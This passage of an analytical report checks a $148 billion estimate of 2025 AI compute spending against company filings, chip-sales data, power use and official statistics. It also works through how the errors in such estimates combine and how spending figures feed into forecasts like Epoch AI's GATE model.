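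Later versions of the filing show how quickly spending grew during 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for the first half of the year, and Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. The difference is $2.05 billion for the third quarter, and subtracting the nine-month figure from the full-year total leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is less certain because the full-year total comes from an earlier draft, which may have classified some costs differently. Even Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its information "is not complete and may be changed".

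In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic had 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its compute bill for the year was only 45% as large. Epoch AI suggested that this might be because Anthropic's growth came late in the year. The quarterly figures show that Anthropic's spending rate in the fourth quarter was 61% above its average for the year. But OpenAI was growing too. If its spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, its fourth-quarter rate was about 35% above average, and Anthropic spent 54% as much as OpenAI in that quarter. Late growth therefore explains only about a third of the gap between 45% and 74%.

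Cheaper chips probably explain much of the rest. If Anthropic had used its full year-end fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout the fourth quarter, it would have paid $1.24 per H100-equivalent hour. The true price was somewhat higher because the fleet was still growing, but it was probably well below what OpenAI paid. A fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs should cost less, so the lower price supports pricing those chips below the H100's rate.

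The two companies together spent $23.6 billion in 2025, or 16% of the $148 billion estimate. Their fleets averaged roughly 1.5–1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 15–18% of the working stock, so the two shares match well. If the $253 billion estimate were right, the companies would account for only 9% of spending and would have paid a little over half the average price. Such large customers probably got some discount, but one that big is hard to believe. The match with the $148 billion estimate is partly circular, because Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's fleet at the start of 2025 from its spending and an assumed price.

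OpenAI's accounts are less useful for this purpose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that leaked audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Microsoft's share is near the $16.3 billion of reported cloud spending, but it may not all be for computing, and OpenAI also rents from other companies.

The two developers also define their computing differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, and records the full revenue. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including them could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25%.

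We can also check whether known users account for a believable share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases |
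| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Data-centre records |

The total is 6.1 million, or 37% of the 16.5 million working at the end of the year. However, the estimates for DeepMind and Meta come largely from the sales data we want to check. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running and gives DeepMind 46% of those, a share that is mostly guesswork.

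That leaves 3.5 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The world's working stock must be at least that large, but there is no comparable check on the other 13 million. Epoch AI suggests that smaller AI companies use some of them and that others run the systems that recommend posts and advertisements on social media.

### Cloud companies' revenue

Cloud companies' AI revenue is a poor check on a rental estimate, because it leaves out chips that owners use themselves and counts resold capacity twice. Both problems are large. Google's finance chief said that only about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue that year. Cloud revenue also includes some payment for AI models, such as part of the roughly $1 billion that Epoch AI estimates cloud companies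 made from selling access to Anthropic's models in 2025.

Individual contracts are more informative when both the price and the number of chips are public. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That is $11.46 per GPU-hour, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour if the GPUs are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes. A rental rate that fits 2025 would therefore be far too low for some contracts a year later.

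### Official investment figures

Government statistics can't confirm the $148 billion because none of them measures chip use. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, July 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the main public data series and their limits.

| Series | What it covers | Why it differs from compute use |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | Land, buildings, servers and networks | Includes spending unrelated to AI and misses leased data centres |
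| Census data-centre construction | Buildings in the United States | Comes before the computing equipment, which is worth more |
| BEA investment in computers | Servers and other computers | Includes ordinary office computers |

When a hyperscaler leases a data centre from another company, the building may not appear in its capital expenditure, so the first series could increasingly understate investment in AI.

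Analysts can estimate the AI part of computer investment by assuming that the rest followed its earlier trend. Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP forward and attributes any investment above it to AI. If companies have since cut back on office computers to pay for AI servers, this method understates AI investment. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may get worse over time as other trends affect the baseline.

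Epoch AI adds the Census construction figures and its own estimate for networking. It starts that estimate from the revenue of Arista, a maker of network switches, and Arista's 19% share of the data-centre market. This gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of it, or $25 billion, to the United States, then adds Nvidia's separate networking equipment.

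Epoch AI estimates that chip purchases ran at an annual rate of $201 billion in July–September 2025, excluding servers and buildings. Purchases can run ahead of use in a boom, so the gap between this figure and the $148 billion rental value isn't a measurement error.

Official data are still useful for checking the sales side. Epoch AI finds that growth in US computer investment since mid-2023 closely tracks net imports of GPUs and the growth in Nvidia's revenue from American customers. This supports the revenue figures behind the chip count, but does not help check the average selling price or the rent.

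### Finding the cause of a gap

When two estimates disagree, it is best to compare their scope first, then timing, then chip mix and finally prices. For example, another analyst might report that the United States used $269 billion of AI computing in 2025, which is 1.8 times the $148 billion estimate for the world.

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | | $269 billion |
| Scope | World instead of United States | $373 billion |
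| Scope | 8,000 available hours instead of 8,760 | $341 billion |
| Timing | Average stock of 10 million instead of 15 million | $227 billion |
| Chip mix | None, since both use one price per H100-equivalent | $227 billion |
| Price | $1.85 instead of $2.84 | $148 billion |

The true gap was a factor of 2.5, but the difference in scope hid part of it. The analyst assumed that the stock grew from 10 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, but the starting figure was too high and the calculation ignored the installation delay. The analyst also used the composite index price for October 2025, which one-year customers didn't pay. With the October one-year price of $1.70, the analyst would have reported $161 billion for the United States. That is only 9% above the estimate of $148 billion for the world, so two quite different estimates would have seemed to agree.

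The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later figure is about 30 gigawatts. The first probably covers only the chips, while the second includes servers and cooling. This difference can be hard to spot because both figures are in gigawatts.

Epoch AI reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and about 20 million in May. The totals differ because the January figure left out the last quarter of 2025, when sales were higher than in any earlier quarter.

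Chip mix comes before price in the comparison because an error in the mix can look like an error in the price. A million GB200s at $3.30 an hour have a rental value of $26.4 billion over 8,000 hours. If another analyst records the same chips as H100s at $1.30, the total is $10.4 billion. Someone who checked prices first might conclude that the second analyst's rent was 61% too low, although both rents are correct for the chips named.

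The same order works for electricity figures, without the price step. The IEA's figure of 155 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres in 2025 equals an average draw of 17.7 gigawatts. On the sales side, 30 gigawatts for 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, the average working stock needed 15 gigawatts at full load. At 60–80% of full load, it drew 9–12 gigawatts, so the IEA's figure is 1.5 to 2 times as high.

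If the chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out had 10% of the world's computing power, including them would raise the sales-based figure to 10–13.3 gigawatts. Both figures are averages for the year, so they cover the same period. The average working fleet in 2025 had fewer Blackwell chips than the total sold by December, and it needed about 15% more power per H100-equivalent. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 11.5–15.3 gigawatts.

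The IEA's figure is still 16–54% higher. A shorter installation delay would close some of the gap, and no delay would raise the estimate to 15–20 gigawatts. Ordinary servers in AI-focused data centres probably also contribute to the gap, but the IEA's total doesn't separate them from AI servers.

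## Which errors matter most

The $148 billion estimate for 2025 is based on the number of chips, the hours and the rent, any of which could be wrong. To decide which one is worth improving, we need to measure their errors in the same way and know how they add up.

### How errors combine

When an estimate multiplies several terms, it is easiest to express each error as a factor. A factor of 1.5 means that the true value could be 1.5 times the central figure, or the central figure divided by 1.5. For a range of values, the factor is the square root of the highest value divided by the lowest. If the errors are independent, the total factor is given by:

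ln(total factor) = √[(ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)² + (ln *c*)²]

Suppose the price is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the number of chips by 1.2 and the scope by 1.1. The squared logarithms are 0.164, 0.033 and 0.009, which add up to 0.207. The square root of that is 0.455, which corresponds to a total factor of about 1.58. If all three errors were in the same direction, the total factor would be almost 2.0. The price accounts for about 80% of the variance. Even a perfect chip count would only reduce the total factor from 1.58 to 1.52.

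A simulation of Amazon's Trainium2 numbers in Epoch AI's documentation illustrates this rule. It starts from the two campuses built for Anthropic and makes little use of Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million chips.

| Input | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Trainium2s at the Indiana campus | 500,000–1 million |
| Trainium2s at the Mississippi campus | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | 70–85% |
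| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | 60–90% |

The simulation gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3–2.7 million, or a factor of 1.44 in either direction. The formula also gives 1.44 if we weight each campus's error by its number of chips. Setting every input to its extreme would give a much wider range, 0.9–3.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of the narrower range.

The ranges we combine should have the same probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI's data-centre estimates usually come with an 80% range, a factor of 1.5 either way. To use one in a simulation of 90% ranges, Epoch AI widened it to a factor of about 1.7. Many ranges for AI chips have no stated probability, because they are the highest and lowest figures analysts have published. A total built from such ranges is a rough guide to the size of the error and shouldn't be called a 90% interval.

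### Errors in the rental estimate

The table replaces the illustrative factors with ones based on the evidence for 2025.

| Source of error | Range | Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation delay | Average working stock of 7.4–13.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.33 | 43% |
| Rent | $1.35–2.27 per H100-equivalent hour | 1.30 | 36% |
| Chips sold | 16% either way | 1.16 | 12% |
| Hours available | 7,300–8,760 a year | 1.10 | 5% |
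| Chip mix | Total of $129–151 billion | 1.08 | 3% |
| Missing chip designers | 0–11% more computing power | 1.05 | 1% |
| Total | | 1.55 | 100% |

The range for the delay is zero to two quarters. The lowest rent is the low end of user cost, including buildings, and the highest is the most OpenAI seems to have paid if its gigawatt figures are for IT power. The range for hours is an assumption, because there is little public data on how often chips are out of service.

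The 16% error for chips sold combines separate errors for Nvidia, Google and all other designers. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 13 million, Google for 3.7 million and the other designers for 3.3 million. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was 15% below Nvidia's own count, so 15% is a cautious error for Nvidia as a whole. For Google and the other designers, an error of 50% matches the upper end of most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips and quarters. These percentages give errors of 1.95 million, 1.85 million and 1.65 million H100-equivalents. If the errors are independent, they combine to 3.2 million, or 16% of the total.

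The estimate of $148 billion is uncertain by a factor of 1.55, which gives a range of roughly $95–230 billion. Knowing exactly how many chips each designer had sold would lower the factor only to 1.51, while knowing the rent would lower it to 1.42 and knowing the installation delay would lower it to 1.39. More precise sales figures would therefore improve the estimate only a little, but it would help a lot if a few large cloud companies disclosed how long they take to install chips.

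The price accounts for much less of the variance here than in the illustration, because several pieces of evidence for 2025 point to similar rents. In 2026 contract length made a much bigger difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares AI data centres' annual revenue per megawatt. It is about $40 million for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, over $20 million for recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, and $9.7–18.7 million for five-year contracts at several companies.

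The range of rents, from $9.7 million to $40 million per megawatt per year, is a factor of 2.0 either side of its geometric midpoint. If we put that factor into the table and leave everything else unchanged, the total factor rises to 2.2 and rent accounts for 80% of the variance. At 435 GB200s per megawatt, the range is about $2.55–10.50 per GPU-hour. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as when the companies signed the contracts. The $18.7 million figure is per megawatt of IT power. With a facility overhead of 1.2, it is equivalent to $15.6 million per megawatt of total power.

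Choosing a contract length removes much of this uncertainty. One-year prices should fall between the three-year and short-term prices, which gives revenue of $20–40 million. That range is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 either way, which lowers the total uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6.

### Electricity and ownership costs

The worst errors in a power-based estimate are avoidable. Assuming that AI used all data-centre electricity would have tripled the chip count for 2025, and assuming that a half-used grid connection is fully used would double it.

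If we knew how much electricity AI data centres use, we could estimate the working stock of chips to within a factor of 1.35. That figure combines three uncertainties: average load is 60–80% of capacity (a factor of 1.15), a gigawatt runs 492,000–714,000 H100s depending on the overheads assumed (1.20), and the chips may be H100s or GB200s (another 1.20). Estimating the working stock from sales and an assumed installation delay gives a factor of 1.38. The power method is about as precise because chips in a warehouse draw no power, so it avoids the installation delay. But it still lacks an independent figure for worldwide AI electricity use.

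The user-cost estimate for 2025 was $108–146 billion, which is an uncertainty of a factor of 1.16 either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast chips lose value. The range assumes an average stock of exactly 10 million H100-equivalents, and adding the uncertainty about the delay raises the factor to 1.38. In a shortage, the market rent can also be far above user cost.

### Errors that move together

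The formula changes if errors are correlated. For two errors with a correlation of ρ, it is:

[ln(total factor)]² = (ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)² + 2ρ (ln *a*)(ln *b*)

With an error factor of 1.5 for the rent and 1.2 for the number of chips, the combined error factor is 1.56 if the errors are unrelated, 1.80 if they always point the same way, and 1.25 if they always point in opposite directions.

Errors in the rents of different chip models are usually in the same direction. Suppose an analyst divides the stock into five chip types of equal value, and each rent could be 30% wrong. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is about 13% wrong. But if the analyst used on-demand prices where one-year prices were needed, all five rents are too high, and the errors don't cancel even if the stock is divided into more types.

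The chip counts for Nvidia, Google and the other designers can also all be too high or all too low, in which case the 16% error for chips sold would be 27%. One possible cause is the price of memory, which every AI chip needs. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year, and IntuitionLabs puts high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind these chips use, at 30–40% of an accelerator's build cost.

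At a gross margin of 75%, the build cost is a quarter of the selling price, so memory accounts for 7.5–10% of the selling price. If the memory's cost doubled and the chip maker passed on only the extra dollars, the selling price would rise by 7.5–10%. If the chip maker kept its percentage margin, the price would rise by 30–40%. An analyst still using last year's prices would overstate the number of chips sold by the same percentage as the price rise. The price of this memory may have risen by less than the sixfold figure for memory in general, but any increase would affect several chip designers at once.

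### Selling prices and investment

The strongest correlation in chip-sales estimates is between the selling price and the number of chips. If we multiply Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips by the selling price behind it, we get Nvidia's revenue back, and any error in the price cancels completely:

investment = (revenue ÷ selling price) × selling price = revenue

An error in the chip price cancels out only if the estimate uses the same price to convert revenue into chips and chips back into dollars. Nvidia's $76.3 billion of Hopper revenue for the fiscal year to January 2025 equals 2.71 million chips at $28,200 each. Valuing those chips at $25,000, the price Epoch AI uses for total cost, gives $67.6 billion, which is 11% too low.

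Epoch AI doesn't publish ranges for total chip costs, but they should be narrow. It assumes that 95–99% of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from hardware, an uncertainty of about 2% either way. Estimates of Google's spending on TPUs in 2025 run from $11 billion to $13 billion, or 9% either way. AMD's AI chip revenue is less certain. Epoch AI puts it at $0.8–1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.27 either way.

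Epoch AI's estimates add up to $50.2 billion of chip purchases for July–September 2025. If the errors are 2% for Nvidia, 9% for Google, 27% for AMD and as much as 50% for Amazon and Huawei, the total is uncertain by about 4.5% when the errors are independent and by 8% when they all point in the same direction. Large errors in the estimates for the other companies have little effect on the total because Nvidia's published revenue makes up so much of it.

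Scope, meaning which costs are counted, causes far more disagreement about investment. Epoch AI counts only the chips. Based on the Bank of Italy's figures, a GB200 costs about $37,200 alone, $41,700 with its share of the rack, and $62,500 with its share of the building. Analysts who agree on every chip sale could therefore report investment totals that differ by a factor of 1.7.

The value of use doesn't benefit from the cancellation:

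value of use from one year's sales = (revenue ÷ selling price) × rent × hours

The selling price now appears only once, so an error in it carries through to the result. The rental rate adds a separate error unrelated to the sales data. The table gives Epoch AI's ranges for selling prices.

| Chip | Selling price | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.13 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 1.14 |
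| Google TPUv7 | $9,800–14,700 | 1.22 |
| AMD MI325X | $10,000–20,000 | 1.41 |

Even the range for the GB200 may be too narrow. Epoch AI also estimated a price of $25,000–32,000 for the B200, based on a production cost of about $6,400 and a gross margin of 75–80%. At the middle of that range, the same revenue would mean about 30% more Blackwell chips were sold. Epoch AI gives this method less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on the B200.

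Errors in product mix also affect the two measures differently. Suppose an analyst assigns $8.7 billion of revenue to Hopper that belongs to Blackwell. Total investment doesn't change, but the estimated rental value of the chips falls from $8.2 billion a year (220,000 Blackwells at 2025 rents) to $4.4 billion (300,000 Hoppers at $1.85 an hour).

### Growth at fixed and current prices

A percentage error that stays the same every year cancels out of a growth rate. If an analyst always counts 20% too many chips, a stock that doubles from 1 million to 2 million still appears to double, from 1.2 million to 2.4 million. If the count is instead 10% too low in the first year and 10% too high in the second, the measured growth is 144% instead of 100%.

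Growth in coverage can produce a much bigger error. Epoch AI's inventory of data centres covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025 and 44% by September 2026. That increase would nearly triple the computing power in the inventory even if nobody had installed any new chips.

Rents change too, so growth in spending depends on whether we hold prices fixed. The table assumes that the chip stock doubles.

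| Change in rents | Growth at current prices | Growth at fixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 30% | 40% | 100% |
| No change | 100% | 100% |
| Rise by 38% | 176% | 100% |

The last row uses SemiAnalysis's measure of the rise in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026. The fixed-price column measures growth in the amount of computing available, and the current-price column measures growth in its value. Both are valid, but only the current-price column measures growth in spending, because multiplying each year's chips by a single rent leaves out changes in rents.

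The choice of rental series also affects the growth estimate. SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by 1% over the same five months, so using it with a doubled stock would give growth of 97% instead of 176%.

Changes in selling prices cause the same problem in sales data. Cambricon's revenue from data-centre chips rose 5.5-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose only 4.4-fold, because the average price went up by 26%. Epoch AI suggests this happened because one large customer, thought to be ByteDance, had received a steep discount in 2024, and because Cambricon found more buyers after the US banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. An analyst who assumed a constant price would have concluded that the number of chips also rose 5.5-fold.

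Fixed prices also have a problem because the growth rate depends on which year's prices we use. Suppose a company keeps 1 million H100s and increases its B200s from 500,000 to 2 million. The more expensive a B200 is relative to an H100, the higher the growth rate we calculate. That relative price changed a lot during 2026.

| Method | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| Spring 2026 rents ($2.82 and $3.68) | 2.2 |
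| Late-November 2026 rents ($2.95 and $9.52) | 2.9 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.6 |

The two sets of rents come from different indexes, so differences in method may explain part of the gap. Economists have long had this problem with computers and other goods whose relative prices change quickly. The usual solution is to take the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices, which is 2.5 here, and to link such estimates year by year.

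### Using spending in forecasts

Forecasters often use spending to predict how much computing AI companies will have. This can mislead them, because spending also rises when computing gets more expensive.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This estimate is the most useful growth figure for this purpose because it doesn't involve rental rates. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

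If the working stock also grew at 2.5-fold a year, it rose by about 47% in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026. If rents for all chips rose by 38%, as they did for H100s on one-year contracts, the rental value of the stock doubled. A forecaster who extrapolated from rental value alone would predict that computing would grow 5.4-fold in a year, more than twice the actual 2.5-fold rate. The same method would later underestimate that growth if rents kept falling, as The Information reported they were doing in late November 2026.

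Spending on chips can also grow at a different rate from computing power. IntuitionLabs gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue as $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 26, 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. If Nvidia's computing power grew at the industry's rate of 150%, its revenue per unit of computing power fell 13%. The comparison is rough because the revenue includes networking and the growth rate also covers other companies' chips.

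The gap is wider for leading AI supercomputers. Epoch AI found that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine. At those rates, cost would rise about sevenfold and performance 16-fold over three years. A forecast that assumed constant computing per dollar would miss more than half of the growth in performance.

Spending on AI services is an even less reliable guide to how much people use AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while prices plunged for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Use surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. Someone who took this slowdown to mean that demand for chips was falling could have been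 badly wrong for much of the year.

For long forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the starting level. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a 1.55-fold error in today's stock shifts the projected date of any future milestone by less than six months. But over three years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies the stock by 16, while 3.3-fold annual growth, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period since 2022, multiplies it by 36.

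### How GATE turns spending into compute

Some forecasting models need a spending figure as an input. In one projection of the number of large AI models, Epoch AI multiplies investment in the largest training run by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. Its scenarios differ in investment but not in speed per dollar, which the model treats as uncertain. An inflated spending forecast would therefore directly inflate the forecast of computing power.

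Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed model of how investment in AI affects the economy. It starts from an H100 that costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year. In the model, hardware research increases this number over time.

*GATE* also assumes that chips become more expensive when companies try to add them quickly. If new chips equal a fraction *r* of the existing stock, the cost is:

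investment ÷ value of existing stock = [(1 + *a* × *r*)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × *a*)

The existing stock is valued at the current price of a chip. The parameter *a* sets how strong the effect is, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2 because factories for advanced chips take around two years to build.

Suppose the stock is 10 million H100s, worth $300 billion, and that *a* is 0.2 and χ is 3 (both invented values). Without the extra cost, another $300 billion would buy 10 million chips. With it, $300 billion would buy 8.5 million, and doubling the investment to $600 billion would buy 15 million, or 77% more.

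The stock then changes according to:

change in stock = new chips − depreciation rate × existing stock

*GATE* puts depreciation at around 30% a year, which is faster than chips break down because it also allows for older chips becoming obsolete. At that rate, the 10 million chips shrink to the equivalent of 7 million, and the $300 billion purchase brings the total to 15.5 million. (The model does this continuously, so a single yearly step is only an approximation.) *GATE*'s stock should therefore be smaller than Epoch AI's count of chips sold, which doesn't subtract retirements or depreciation.

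The last step adjusts for software. Studies cited in *GATE* found that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every nine to 16 months. Unlike new hardware, better software also improves the chips already bought. After a year of these improvements, the 15.5 million chips can do as much as 26–39 million could with the old software. "Effective compute", *GATE*'s term for this total, therefore grows by a factor of 2.6–3.9 when the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.55.

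Investment in *GATE* means purchases, so a rental series is the wrong input. Suppose rents rise by 38% and a forecaster raises the $300 billion investment figure by the same percentage. The model will then add 11.1 million chips instead of 8.5 million, although nobody has bought the other 2.7 million. A rise in chip prices is also hard to represent, because hardware efficiency in *GATE* can only go up. The forecaster would have to treat the higher prices as part of the cost of expanding quickly.

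The spending estimate also affects the model's starting point. *GATE* sets the share of work that AI has already automated so that compute spending as a share of GDP in the model matches the actual share. For 2025, using the composite rent instead of the one-year rent would make that target 1.7 times as high, and the model would presumably start with more work automated than it should.
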